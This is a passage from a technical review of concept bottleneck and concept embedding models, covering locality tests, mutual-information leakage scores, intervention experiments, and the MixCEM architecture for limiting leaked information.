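- In the masking test, the team blacks out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept. Only the first should have much effect.

The team ran the adversarial test on artificial pictures with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent, so the shape at one position gave no information about the others. A seven-layer CBM predicted every concept correctly, but changes outside the relevant region could still move its concept scores by 1.00, the whole range. The same kind of change could move the CEM's scores by 0.72. The adversarial changes can produce very unnatural pictures, so the results show what is possible more than what is likely in use.

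The substitution results cover only ordinary CBMs, and the experiments on network depth and on changes to the training procedure also left out CEMs. In the substitution results, the CBMs' scores became more stable when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. However, the substitute may also differ inside the relevant region, so a change in the score does not always indicate a failure of locality.

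The masking test did include CEMs. The table gives the average change in the concept score. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs, and its concepts here are ten kinds of object.

| Dataset | Model | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Artificial shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
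| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |

For both models on CUB, hiding the relevant body part had almost the same effect as hiding a different one. In one example, masking a bird's tail did not change the predicted tail colour. CUB's species-level labels encourage this behaviour, because a model can reduce its concept loss by inferring a hidden tail's colour from the rest of the bird.

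Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs as one way to improve locality, but the masking results hardly support this. On the photographs, CEM scores changed less overall than CBM scores but were no more selective. On the artificial shapes, masking the relevant region affected the CBM almost ten times as much as masking an unrelated one, while the two effects were nearly equal for the CEM. The shape figures are less certain than the others because, according to their caption, the team did not run the masking test on this dataset.

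All three tests measure only the concept score, so for CEMs they may understate how much irrelevant parts of the image affect the embedding and, through it, the label.

In 2021, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues raised a similar concern in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output. According to Galliamov and colleagues, they found that concept predictions often did not depend on meaningful parts of the input, whether training was independent, sequential or joint. The work predates CEMs, so it covers only models that represent each concept by a single number.

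## How much extra information do mutual-information measures find?

Mutual information tests leakage more directly than a probe's AUC does. Researchers can estimate how much a learned concept reduces uncertainty about the label or about another concept, then subtract the reduction that the annotation alone provides. When each concept is a single number, this method distinguishes leaky models from clean ones fairly well. For concept embeddings, it indicates that the vectors hold information about the label and about other concepts, but it has not yet reliably measured how many bits are excess.

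### The CTL and ICL scores

Parisini and colleagues turned their two definitions of leakage into scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y)).

A concept's CTL is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the learned concept removes beyond the share that the annotation removes. A model's CTL is the average of these values over its concepts.

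The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes a similar comparison for every pair of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)·H(cⱼ))).

A model's ICL is the average over all pairs.

In the two-lamp example, the label is c₁ XOR c₂, the embedding of c₁ is (c₁, c₂) and the embedding of c₂ is c₂. The label has 1 bit of entropy, and neither annotation alone gives any information about it. The embedding of c₁ determines the label, so CTL₁ is 1. CTL₂ is 0, so the average CTL is 0.5. The two embeddings share 1 bit and have entropies of 2 bits and 1 bit, so the first term of the ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The annotations are independent, so the second term is 0 and the ICL is about 0.71.

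In rich representations, unrelated content can lower the ICL because the measure divides by the entropies. If the embedding of c₁ also stored 6 bits about the sky, its entropy would be 8 bits and the ICL would fall to 1/√8, or about 0.35, although the embedding would still hold all of c₂. The ICL can also be high when neither embedding holds the other concept. If the embeddings were (c₁, s) and (c₂, s), where s is a random speck that is black or white, they would share 1 bit and the ICL would be 0.5.

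Both scores lie between 0 and 1 when every variable has finitely many values. The entropy of a continuous concept score depends on the resolution, as with wing length, so the ICL of a soft concept bottleneck model (CBM) also depends on how the estimator handles resolution.

### Tests on single-number models

Parisini and colleagues first checked the scores on hard CBMs, where leakage should be zero. Unlike the probe-based oracle impurity score (OIS), CTL and ICL did not differ significantly from zero on any dataset, however closely related the true concepts were.

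Clipping negative differences to zero helps explain this result. A model that mispredicts some concepts usually loses information about the label, and CTL, unlike OIS, doesn't count such losses. Clipping also reduces the effect of random errors. If the estimated difference for a clean concept is typically off by 0.02 in either direction, the average after clipping is about 0.008, compared with 0.04 for OIS.

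The next test compared pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy. On 3dshapes(0), two soft CBMs both had concept and label accuracies of 1.000. Their training differed only in the concept-loss weight λ, which was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. Replacing all the concept scores with the true values left the label accuracy of the λ = 0.1 model unchanged but lowered that of the λ = 0.01 model by 67 percentage points. The second model's label predictor had learned to rely on fine differences between scores, which the correction removed. On TabularToy(0.25), a soft and a logit CBM both predicted about 99% of labels correctly, but the logit model lost 30 points after correction and the soft model lost none. CTL and ICL were clearly higher for the leakier model in each pair, while the uncertainty in OIS was too large to separate the two models.

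The team then trained many soft and logit CBMs with different values of λ. The table gives each score's correlation with the accuracy gap described earlier for OIS, which is the accuracy a model loses under full correction:

| Dataset setting | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy(0.25) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy(0.75) | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites(0) | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
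| dSprites(4) | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes(0) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes(5) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL has a higher correlation with lost accuracy than OIS in all eight settings, and its correlation is statistically significant in every one. ICL's is significant in five. A correlation of 0.84 means that CTL accounts for about 71% of the variation in lost accuracy. On HAM10K, where the correlation is 0.49, it accounts for only 24%.

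The models in each setting differed mainly in λ and in whether they used scores or logits, so any quantity that falls as λ rises would correlate to some extent with the lost accuracy. This makes these correlations weaker evidence than the matched pairs, whose equal accuracy rules out the simplest alternative explanation.

### Why the scores do not carry over to vectors

Mutual information between continuous variables has to be estimated from data, and Parisini and colleagues used the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger estimator. For each example, the estimator finds the distance to the third-nearest other example, measured on both variables together. It then counts how many examples lie within that distance on one variable alone. The counts are large when the variables are unrelated, because many examples are then close in one variable but far away in the other. A close relationship makes the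 counts small and the estimate high.

The method depends on neighbours being close, but in many dimensions they are far apart. If the 1,000 examples in the TabularToy test set were spread evenly along a line, a stretch holding three of them would cover 0.3% of the line's length. If they were spread evenly through a 16-dimensional cube, a box holding three would need sides about 70% as long as the cube's. An estimate based on such a wide neighbourhood blurs fine structure and is usually too low. Real embeddings don't fill their space evenly, so the error is probably smaller than this example suggests, but it is hard to predict.

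CTL subtracts the annotation's information about the label from the embedding's, and the two estimates would have different errors. Suppose an embedding carries 0.6 bits about a label with 1 bit of entropy, and the annotation carries 0.4 bits. The correct CTL is 0.2. If the estimate for the embedding is only 0.3 bits but the estimate for the single-number annotation is correct, the difference is negative and the CTL is 0. The problem is worse for the ICL, because the estimator would have to handle two embeddings at once, a total of 32 dimensions.

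Parisini and colleagues therefore dropped the subtraction for concept embedding models (CEMs). They used three averages instead and compared them only between CEMs, whose embeddings all had 16 dimensions.

| Measure | What it averages | Value for the lamps | Value for faithful lamp embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label information | I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Other-concept information | I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ)/H(cⱼ), for different i and j | 0.5 | 0 |
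| Own-concept information | I(ĉᵢ; cᵢ)/H(cᵢ) | 1 | 1 |

Own-concept information is a scaled version of the sufficiency condition and equals 1 when every embedding is sufficient for its concept. The second measure uses the other concept's annotation instead of its embedding. This limits the number of dimensions to 17 and prevents two embeddings from raising the value just because they share an irrelevant speck.

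The printed formula for other-concept information seems to contain an error. It sums only the pairs in which j is smaller than i, so it counts c₁ in the embedding of c₂ but not c₂ in the embedding of c₁. For the lamps it would give 0, although one embedding fully contains the other concept. The 0.5 in the table comes from counting both directions.

### What the substitutes found in CEMs

Parisini and colleagues trained CEMs with different values of λ and of p_int, the probability that RandInt replaces a concept score with its true value. Across these models, label accuracy was positively correlated with label information, and concept accuracy was not related to either.

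Unsurprisingly, the CEMs' label accuracy depended on how much label information their embeddings held, because the label predictor receives only the embeddings. The lack of a link between label accuracy and concept accuracy is more informative. The full concept sets of all five datasets determine the label almost perfectly, and the label predictor had several layers on every dataset except TabularToy. A model that predicted the label from its concepts could therefore have been accurate, and its label accuracy would have risen as its concept predictions improved.

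In soft and logit CBMs, raising λ reduces leakage until it reaches a minimum. In CEMs, raising λ and p_int increased concept accuracy and the information embeddings held about their own concepts, as it should. More surprisingly, information about other concepts increased in much the same way. The team found no setting that improved concept learning while reducing the information about other concepts.

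They also calculated CTL and ICL for the CEMs' concept scores, where the original definitions apply because each score is a single number. Both measures fell as concept supervision increased, just as in a CBM. However, the label predictor takes the vectors as input, and the information about other concepts in those vectors had increased. Checking only the concept scores of a strongly supervised CEM would therefore wrongly suggest that it leaked little.

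Parisini and colleagues describe this as a transfer of leaked information from the scores to the vectors. That may be correct, but the two trends could occur without one. Strong supervision pushes the scores towards 0 and 1, so they can carry less extra information whatever happens in the vectors. CTL and ICL also subtract the information that the annotations provide, while the measures for vectors do not.

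### How much of the rise is leakage?

The missing subtraction creates a problem for the finding about other concepts. In the earlier example, where white wings and white tails agree in 80% of birds, knowing the true value of "white wings" provides 0.28 bits about "white tail". Suppose an embedding holds only a guess about the wings. If the guess is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the tail, the embedding carries about 0.10 bits about the tail. Better supervision that makes the guess perfect raises this to 0.28 bits. Other-concept information almost triples without any leakage, because the embedding represents the wings more accurately and the wings really are related to the tail.

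By their own definition, interconcept leakage is information beyond what the annotations share, so a rise in the unsubtracted measure does not establish it. How serious this is depends on the dataset:

- In dSprites(0), the concepts are unrelated by construction. A faithful embedding would carry no information about other concepts at any value of λ, so any real increase would be leakage.
- In TabularToy(0.25), the hidden variables have a correlation of 0.25, which makes two concepts agree in 58% of examples. A faithful embedding would carry only about 0.02 bits about each of the other concepts. The clusters that the team saw in the embeddings on this dataset, which matched the values of the other two concepts, are therefore hard to explain by correlation alone.
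- In CUB, many concepts occur together, so real relationships between them could account for a substantial part of an increase.

Label information needs a baseline too, because a useful concept carries information about the label. In CUB, a binary concept carries at most 1 bit and the species label about 7.6 bits, so a faithful embedding cannot score above 0.13 (1/7.6). Unless the estimator had overshot, a higher score would show excess information, even without an estimate of how much label information the annotation carries. The team compared the CEMs with one another and did not use such a limit.

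A better baseline would have the same number of dimensions as the embeddings. For example, one could replace each embedding with a 16-dimensional vector that depends only on the true concept value and random noise, then run the same estimator on these vectors. The dimension-related errors might not cancel exactly, since they depend on the shape of the data, but this would be fairer than comparing a vector with a single number.

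### Measuring the whole bottleneck with classifiers

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid distances between neighbours. They define leakage as the information that the learned concepts add about the label once all the true concept values are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here ĉ and c stand for all the concepts together. The estimate takes three steps.

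1. Train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts alone.
2. Train a second classifier to predict the label from the true and the learned concepts together.
3. On test examples, calculate each classifier's average log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The leakage estimate is the first loss minus the second.

A classifier's loss estimates the remaining uncertainty only if its probabilities are realistic, so the team also adjusted each classifier's confidence on separate data.

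This measure can disagree with the scores of Parisini and colleagues. In the lamp example, the two true concepts determine the label, so H(y | c) is 0 and nothing else can add information about the label. The conditional measure is therefore 0 bits, whereas the CTL is 0.5 and the ICL is 0.71.

The Dot task, with its two random arrows, gives the opposite result. Suppose each concept's embedding holds the exact direction of its own arrow. One arrow's direction alone provides no information about whether the two arrows are less than 90° apart, and the directions are independent, so CTL and ICL are both 0. Together, though, the embeddings determine the label, so a sufficiently flexible predictor could always be right. The conditional measure is 0.81 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known.

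| Case | CTL | ICL | Conditional measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lamps | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 bits |
| Dot, with exact directions | 0 | 0 | 0.81 bits |

The conditional measure is suited to incomplete concept sets. On the full CUB set, where the annotations determine the species, it would be about zero even if every embedding encoded the species. It also cannot show which embeddings leak information, because it is computed on the whole bottleneck at once.

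Makonnen and colleagues also suggest dividing their measure by its maximum possible value, I(y; x | c). On Dot, the original CEM's accuracy implies that its bottleneck holds at least 0.62 bits of the 0.81 available, so its leakage is at least about three quarters of the maximum.

To test the estimator, the team generated data in which they could control the leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 random features, and the first b features determined the probabilities of 50 or 200 binary concepts. The team constructed the "learned" scores directly, without training a model to predict the concepts, by mixing the information behind the concepts with a leakage term computed from the remaining features. A small random network generated one of five labels from the true concepts and the same leakage term. A larger b leaves fewer features for the leakage term, so the estimate should fall as b rises.

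It did so in nearly all settings, but the choice of classifier mattered. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the clearest trend. A simple neural network worked reasonably well when there was little noise. Random forests often gave negative estimates, which are impossible for a true mutual information. This can happen because the second classifier has twice as many inputs and may learn worse from limited data. In the smallest datasets, with 200 concepts, it had 350 training examples for 400 inputs. This difficulty can also make positive estimates too low.

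This test checks whether the estimate moves in the right direction, but not whether the number of bits is right, because the team compared the estimates with an expected trend rather than known values. A preliminary experiment with trained soft CBMs also gave the expected trend, with less leakage at higher λ. All the data were artificial. The paper often refers to "concept embeddings", but every representation it tested had one number per concept. Researchers could apply the method to a CEM, since classifiers accept vectors, but the second classifier would need much more data. On CUB, it would receive 1,792 numbers from the bottleneck in addition to the 112 true concepts.

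### A comparison of four architectures

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) calculated CTL and ICL for several architectures, including the CEM, on artificial data. The images show cartoon robots of two equally common types, and a robot's type depends on features such as the shape of its head, mouth and feet. There are ten kinds of foot, five pointed and five flat, but the training images contain only six. Each of these six is a separate concept in a set of 12, which imitates what annotators might list after seeing a limited sample.

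| Architecture | Extra label information (CTL) | Extra information shared between concepts (ICL) |
|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The CEM's values are almost twice the CBM's. Because the label has 1 bit of entropy, a CTL of 0.098 means an average CEM concept carries about 0.1 bits of extra information about the robot's type. The comparison comes from a single training run of each model, with no margin of error, so the order of the CEM and ProbCBM could easily change in another run. The CBM's value is not zero even though its concept detectors were trained only on concept labels, which fits the earlier finding that single scores can leak without joint training.

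It is also unclear whether these figures describe the CEM's concept scores or its embeddings. Skirzyński and colleagues explain CTL as the extra label information in "a predicted concept", and they state that both measures are zero when "concept predictions" carry nothing beyond the concept values. This wording suggests that they measured the concept scores, although the paper does not say so outright. If they did, the 0.098 describes scores that the CEM's label predictor never receives on their own, and the embeddings may hold far more. If they measured the embeddings, the subtraction suffers from the dimension problem. Either way, 0.098 is not a reliable measure of leakage in the embeddings.

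The near-zero values for ECBM have a different explanation. ECBM is an energy-based model, which scores how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together and searches for the combination that fits best. Its score has three terms, which connect image to label, image to concepts, and concepts to label. In ordinary prediction, the first two terms have a weight of 1 and the third has a weight of 0.01. The label therefore comes almost entirely from the image, so the concept predictions don't need to carry extra information about it.

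CTL and ICL measure only the concept predictions, so they cannot detect information that bypasses those predictions. A model that ignored its concepts could score a perfect zero on both. A low score is evidence of a faithful bottleneck only when the label depends on the concepts.

### Foot shape in the embeddings

The same benchmark contains a test of the embeddings themselves that avoids the baseline problem. Some of its robots have one of the four kinds of foot that never appeared in training. For these robots, all six foot concepts are absent, and the other body parts vary independently of the feet. The true concept values therefore provide no information about whether the feet are pointed or flat, so any such information in the foot embeddings is excess.

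Skirzyński and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to predict foot shape from the six foot embeddings that four trained CEMs produced for these robots. For every CEM, the classifier was at least 99.4% accurate on robots it had not been fitted to. Two of the four unseen kinds are pointed and two are flat, so foot shape carries 1 bit, and predicting it this accurately requires more than 0.9 bits. The six embeddings together therefore held almost a full bit that none of their annotations contained. This does not show how much any one embedding held.

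The CEMs could hardly use this bit. When the team fitted the classifier on the training robots and tested it on the unseen kinds of foot, its accuracy ranged from 90% for one CEM to 30% for another, which is worse than guessing. The embeddings evidently stored foot shape differently for familiar and unfamiliar feet, and each CEM's label predictor had learned only from familiar ones. Changing the feet from flat to pointed shifted the predictor's output much less for unfamiliar feet than for familiar ones, in one CEM by 0.1 instead of 8.4 on the logit scale. The CEMs identified the type of about 90% of the robots with familiar feet, but only 71% to 83% of those with unfamiliar feet.

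## Do successful interventions show that an embedding stands for its concept?

Successful interventions show that a model responds to the concept values it receives, but they don't show that its embeddings represent those concepts. In a concept embedding model (CEM), correcting a concept's value only selects one of two vectors, and the selected vector can encode any information the model has computed from the input.

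The argument for testing faithfulness with interventions is still reasonable. A model could predict every concept correctly but base its label on something else, and concept accuracy would not reveal this. If correcting the concepts improves the label, the label predictor must be using them. Espinosa Zarlenga makes this case, describing interventions as an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used accuracy after interventions to measure how far users can trust a CEM.

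### Corrections and deliberate mistakes

In the original experiments, the team trained five models of each type and corrected randomly chosen concepts in test images from CUB and CelebA. The CEM's label accuracy rose markedly as they corrected more concepts. The hybrid concept bottleneck model (CBM) was unresponsive to corrections, and after several of them its accuracy fell behind even that of the models that represent each concept with one number.

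CEMs responded much less to corrections when trained without RandInt, the training step that sets some concept scores to their true values. On CUB, raising the probability of replacing a score slightly lowered accuracy when no concepts were corrected but made corrections more effective. This benefit levelled off at a probability of about 0.25.

RandInt worked less well in models that represent each concept with a single number. It helped them slightly on CUB, where the concepts determine the species, but seemed to hurt them on CelebA, where two of the eight attributes behind the label are missing from the concepts. The team suggests that a replaced score has no spare capacity, so the label predictor may learn to depend less on that concept. In a CEM, the label loss can still adjust the vector that the true value selects, so RandInt lets the CEM store label information that survives a correction.

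The team also simulated careless experts by setting concepts to the wrong values. Hard and soft CBMs quickly lost accuracy, while the CEM lost little after a few mistakes. The hybrid CBM responded as little to mistakes as it did to corrections. The team presented the CEM's tolerance as an advantage and suggested that its "incorrect" embeddings still carry information about the label.

If that explanation is right, the tolerance is evidence against faithfulness. A CelebA label determines all six concepts, so setting one to the wrong value rules out the correct label. A label predictor that received only the concept values and always chose a label consistent with them would therefore be wrong after every such mistake. But part of the tolerance could arise even with faithful embeddings, because a predictor trained on error-prone scores can learn not to rely too heavily on any single concept.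 On CUB, the concepts also overlap so much that the true species may remain the best match after one or two errors.

### What a correction replaces

Correcting a concept in a soft CBM erases everything the model had stored in that concept's score, but in a CEM the correction selects a vector that the model computed from the photograph. Any information about the species or the background in that vector therefore remains, even after a person has corrected every concept.

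A variation on the two-lamp example shows how far a successful intervention can be from a faithful embedding. Suppose a curtain hides the left lamp, so the model can detect only the right one. The label is again c₁ XOR c₂, which is 1 when exactly one lamp is on. For the left lamp, the model computes two one-number vectors:

- c⁺ is what the label would be if the left lamp were on, which is 1 − c₂.
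- c⁻ is what the label would be if the left lamp were off, which is c₂.

The concept score is always 0.5 because the model has no evidence about the left lamp. The label predictor reads only this embedding.

| Left lamp (c₁) | Right lamp (c₂) | Label | c⁺ | c⁻ | Embedding before correction | Embedding after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
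| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Before the correction, the embedding is always 0.5, so the label predictor is right half the time, no better than chance. If someone looks behind the curtain and enters the true state of the left lamp, the embedding becomes identical to the label and the predictor is always right, so the intervention is as successful as possible. But the corrected embedding carries 1 bit about the label and 0 bits about the left lamp, because the XOR label alone gives no information about either lamp.

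The improvement depended on the person's answer, so the model as a whole does use the concept. But it uses the concept to choose between two guesses about the label, and the vector that reaches the label predictor contains only the chosen guess. Training on real images is unlikely to produce such a pure case, because most concepts are visible and the concept loss pushes c⁺ and c⁻ to reveal them jointly. A CEM's vectors could still consist partly of such guesses.

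### Correcting every concept

A more decisive check is to correct every concept and compare the model's accuracy with that of a predictor trained only on the true concept values. A fully corrected hard or soft CBM cannot beat the best such predictor, because its label predictor receives only the concept values. A CEM can, and any surplus accuracy must come from information outside the annotated concepts. For example, the true concepts in the Dot task allow at most 75% accuracy, so if a CEM scored 90% with both concepts corrected, at least 15 points would come from other information.

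The 2022 experiments already contain a comparison of this kind. The label predictor in an independently trained soft CBM learns only from true concept values, so correcting all of the model's concepts gives the required baseline. On CelebA, corrections improved this model only mildly, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CEMs outperformed it by a large margin. The baseline's low accuracy is not due to its label predictor being linear, because a linear predictor can pick the most common of the four remaining labels for each combination of the six concepts, which is the best possible prediction from the concepts alone. The CEM's lead therefore appears to come from information about the two missing attributes.

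On CUB, where the concepts determine the species, the independent CBM tended to respond better to corrections than the CEM did. A label predictor that receives all the true concept values can be almost perfect on this dataset, so the CEM's extra information could improve predictions only slightly and could still cause errors.

Espinosa Zarlenga applied similar reasoning to the hybrid CBM with 500 unannotated units, trained on 22 CUB concepts. After several corrections, this model was more accurate than an independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected, which Espinosa Zarlenga interpreted as a likely sign of leakage. This evidence is weaker if the independent CBM was poorly trained, because the hybrid model would then be more accurate even without leakage.

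The check also can't rule out extra information in a CEM's embeddings, even though it can detect it. When the concept set is complete, a predictor trained on the true concepts is already right nearly 100% of the time, so a CEM can't do noticeably better, however much extra information its embeddings hold.

### Poor and good results

Parisini and colleagues describe poor intervention results in single-number CBMs as a sign of leakage with perfect specificity but poor sensitivity. This means that a poor result always indicates leakage, but a good one does not rule it out.

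If accuracy falls when a person replaces the scores with true values, the label predictor must have relied on something in the scores that the true values lack. This happened with the soft CBM on 3dshapes, which lost 67 points. Parisini and colleagues compare each model with a separately trained label predictor of the same type, so they don't mistake the effect of an overly simple predictor for leakage. "Perfect" may still be too strong for logit CBMs. If a label predictor has learned from logits of around 8 and −8, replacing them with 1 and 0 could reduce its accuracy just because those values never appeared in training.

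A good result is less informative because a label predictor may not use the leaked information. In the earlier example of scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, each score holds 1 excess bit. If the label predictor's output depends only on whether the score is above 0.5, replacing the scores with ones and zeros does not lower its accuracy, so no intervention reveals the leak.

Leakage can even produce good intervention results in a CEM. Suppose both vectors of every concept contain a complete code for the species. The label will be right whichever vectors a person selects, so full correction does not lower accuracy and the model looks perfect by the standard for single-number CBMs. Parisini and colleagues found that CEMs with severe leakage could be as accurate after full correction as a predictor trained on the true concepts. Removing the leaked information from such a model could make its intervention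 results worse.

Corrections would also reveal the species-code model, because they would never change its labels. We therefore need to distinguish accuracy after correction from improvement due to correction. Parisini and colleagues point out that CEMs trained without RandInt are accurate but improve only mildly, and suggest that their vectors may encode the concept's state only weakly. CEMs trained with RandInt also improve when corrected, which the species code cannot explain.

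### Alignment leakage

Parisini and colleagues propose that part of this improvement comes from what they call alignment leakage. For each example, they call the vector that matches the concept's true value aligned and the other unaligned. For a bird with white wings, c⁺ is aligned and c⁻ is unaligned. A correction always selects the aligned vector. If the aligned vectors contain more information about the label than the unaligned vectors, corrections will improve label prediction even if the label predictor doesn't use the concept itself.

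RandInt encourages this difference because, whenever it replaces a score, the label loss adjusts only the aligned vector. The active vector for "white wings" is therefore trained more to help identify white-winged birds, and the inactive vector is trained more to help identify other birds.

The team's score for alignment leakage uses the share of the uncertainty about the label that a vector removes, averaged over concepts. Writing this share as Ĩ, the score is

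Ĩ(aligned c⁺; y) − Ĩ(unaligned c⁺; y) + Ĩ(aligned c⁻; y) − Ĩ(unaligned c⁻; y).

Suppose the active vectors remove 60% of the uncertainty about the label when aligned and 45% when unaligned, and the inactive vectors remove 50% and 40%. The score is the sum of the two differences, 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the aligned vectors have no advantage, and the maximum is 2.

Adding the two differences cancels out the effect of an imbalance between the groups of examples. If only ten species have white wings, identifying a bird's species takes fewer bits among white-winged birds than among the rest, so every vector appears less informative among the white-winged birds. This lowers the figures for both aligned active vectors and unaligned inactive vectors, but the formula adds the first figure and subtracts the second.

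The CEMs' alignment leakage scores differed significantly from zero on TabularToy(0.25) and CUB, and were higher with strong concept supervision and frequent replacement by RandInt. The CEMs showed no alignment leakage on dSprites(0), 3dshapes(0) or HAM10K, so this leakage cannot be the general reason why CEMs respond to corrections.

Vectors can have an alignment score of 0 without being faithful. In the curtain example, the aligned vector equals the yes/no label and the unaligned vector is always its opposite. Either vector removes all uncertainty about the label, so the alignment score is 0. Yet selecting the aligned vector raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and neither vector represents the left lamp.

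### Leakage poisoning

Information that remains after a correction can also be harmful. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studied interventions on inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as noisy photographs. Interventions should be especially useful there, because a person can often still recognise the concepts in a noisy picture.

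The team added salt-and-pepper noise, which corrupts scattered pixels in an image. CEMs were significantly less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, even after the team corrected every concept. For soft CBMs, accuracy on clean and noisy images converged to the same value as the team corrected more concepts, because full correction leaves no information from the image.

In the birdwatcher example, the correction selected the active vector (2, 0), which contributed 2 to a species whose weights were 1 and −1. Suppose this is the right species and noise changes the active vector to (−1, 3). The person makes the same correction, but the contribution is now −4, so the embedding counts against the right species even though the concept value is correct. The team calls this effect leakage poisoning.

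This comparison also tests minimality, even when the concept set is complete. If the selected vectors depended only on the true concept values, noise could not affect the label after full correction, so any remaining difference between clean and noisy images must come from information that the concepts do not carry. In the team's two-dimensional plots for CUB, CEM bottlenecks for clean and noisy images formed clearly different distributions, which remained distinct after full correction.

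The team also proposed a minimum standard for interventions, which they call bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that receives only those concept values. They estimated this minimum by training a small network on the concept values alone. On noisy images, most models that let extra information through failed to meet the standard reliably, so a person could have done better by ignoring the image and using only the concept values.

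### Separating the concept from the rest

The same paper introduced the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), which keeps a fixed part and an input-dependent part for each concept.

1. The model learns a fixed active vector c̄⁺ and a fixed inactive vector c̄⁻ for each concept. These are the same for every input.
2. For each input, two linear layers compute residual vectors r⁺ and r⁻, which can hold information that the concepts leave out. The concept score p is computed from the sums of the fixed and residual vectors.
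3. A gate reduces the residual when the model is uncertain about the concept. The active vector becomes c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺, where H(p) is the entropy of the score in bits. The inactive vector is built the same way.
4. The model mixes c⁺ and c⁻ by the score, as in a CEM, and passes the result to a linear label predictor.

The gate uses the fact that the models' concept predictions were more uncertain on noisy images. Suppose the fixed active vector is (2, 0). On a clean photograph, the score is 0.95, which has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the gate keeps 71% of the residual (0.4, 0.2) and the active vector becomes (2.29, 0.14). On a noisy copy, the score is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the gate keeps only 3% of the residual (−3, 3) and the vector becomes (1.91, 0.09), still close to the fixed one. But if the model were confidently wrong about the noisy image, the gate would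 let the corrupted residual through. The team can recalibrate the scores on separate data after training to make them a better guide to uncertainty.

MixCEM's training prepares the model to work without residuals in two ways. It adds an extra label loss, called the prior loss, for which the model predicts the label using only the fixed vectors, selected by the true concept values. It also randomly sets residuals to zero. MixCEM uses RandInt as well, although RandInt made much less difference than in ordinary CEMs.

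MixCEMs remained highly responsive to interventions when trained with the prior loss but without the concept loss. Responding well to interventions therefore depends on how a model learns to use true concept values, and does not require training it to predict those concepts from the input.

MixCEM lost little accuracy on clean images. The table shows label accuracy without corrections, averaged over three training runs. AwA2 contains photographs of 50 animal species. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and its concept labels are machine-generated.

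| Dataset | Concepts | Soft CBM | CEM | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 71.0% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| CUB, incomplete | 22 | 56.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 87.5% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| AwA2, incomplete | 9 | 76.3% | 90.1% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 143 | 77.0% | 80.1% | 78.6% |
| CelebA | 6 | 24.2% | 34.9% | 35.6% |

MixCEM's advantage was larger when the team corrected concepts in noisy images. It improved most on the incomplete version of AwA2, where it beat the CEM by up to about 48% and IntCEM, the variant trained to respond better to corrections, by up to about 41%. MixCEM usually met the minimum standard but fell short on CIFAR-10 and, briefly, on CelebA. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that unreliable concept labels caused both exceptions. They report similar advantages for blurred, downsampled and distorted images.

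When all concepts were corrected, MixCEM outperformed the concept-only predictor on noisy images from CelebA and the incomplete AwA2. By the full-correction check, its embeddings still held useful information that the concepts do not contain. MixCEM limits the damage this information can do, but it does not make the embeddings minimal.

Without corrections, the gate protected accuracy only modestly. On the incomplete CUB task, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced the CEM's accuracy from 74.4% to 24.1% and MixCEM's from 74.5% to 29.7%.

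The team also tested the models on misleading backgrounds. In the TravelingBirds dataset, each species appears against one kind of scene during training and a different one in the test. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for example, are shown against aircraft carriers in training and saunas in the test. When the concept set was incomplete and every available concept was corrected, MixCEM's accuracy on the new backgrounds was more than 10 points higher than IntCEM's. The team attributes this robustness to the fixed vectors, which cannot carry information about the background. With the complete concept set and no corrections, ProbCBM, which also builds on fixed vectors, did better than MixCEM.

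MixCEM still depends on people recognising the concepts. If noise makes a bird's wings unrecognisable, nobody can correct "white wings", and the model may not fully block the corrupted information in that embedding. On incomplete tasks, even with every concept corrected, MixCEMs did not always regain their clean-image accuracy, so the input could still affect the label.

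## Can an embedding be trained to hold only its concept?

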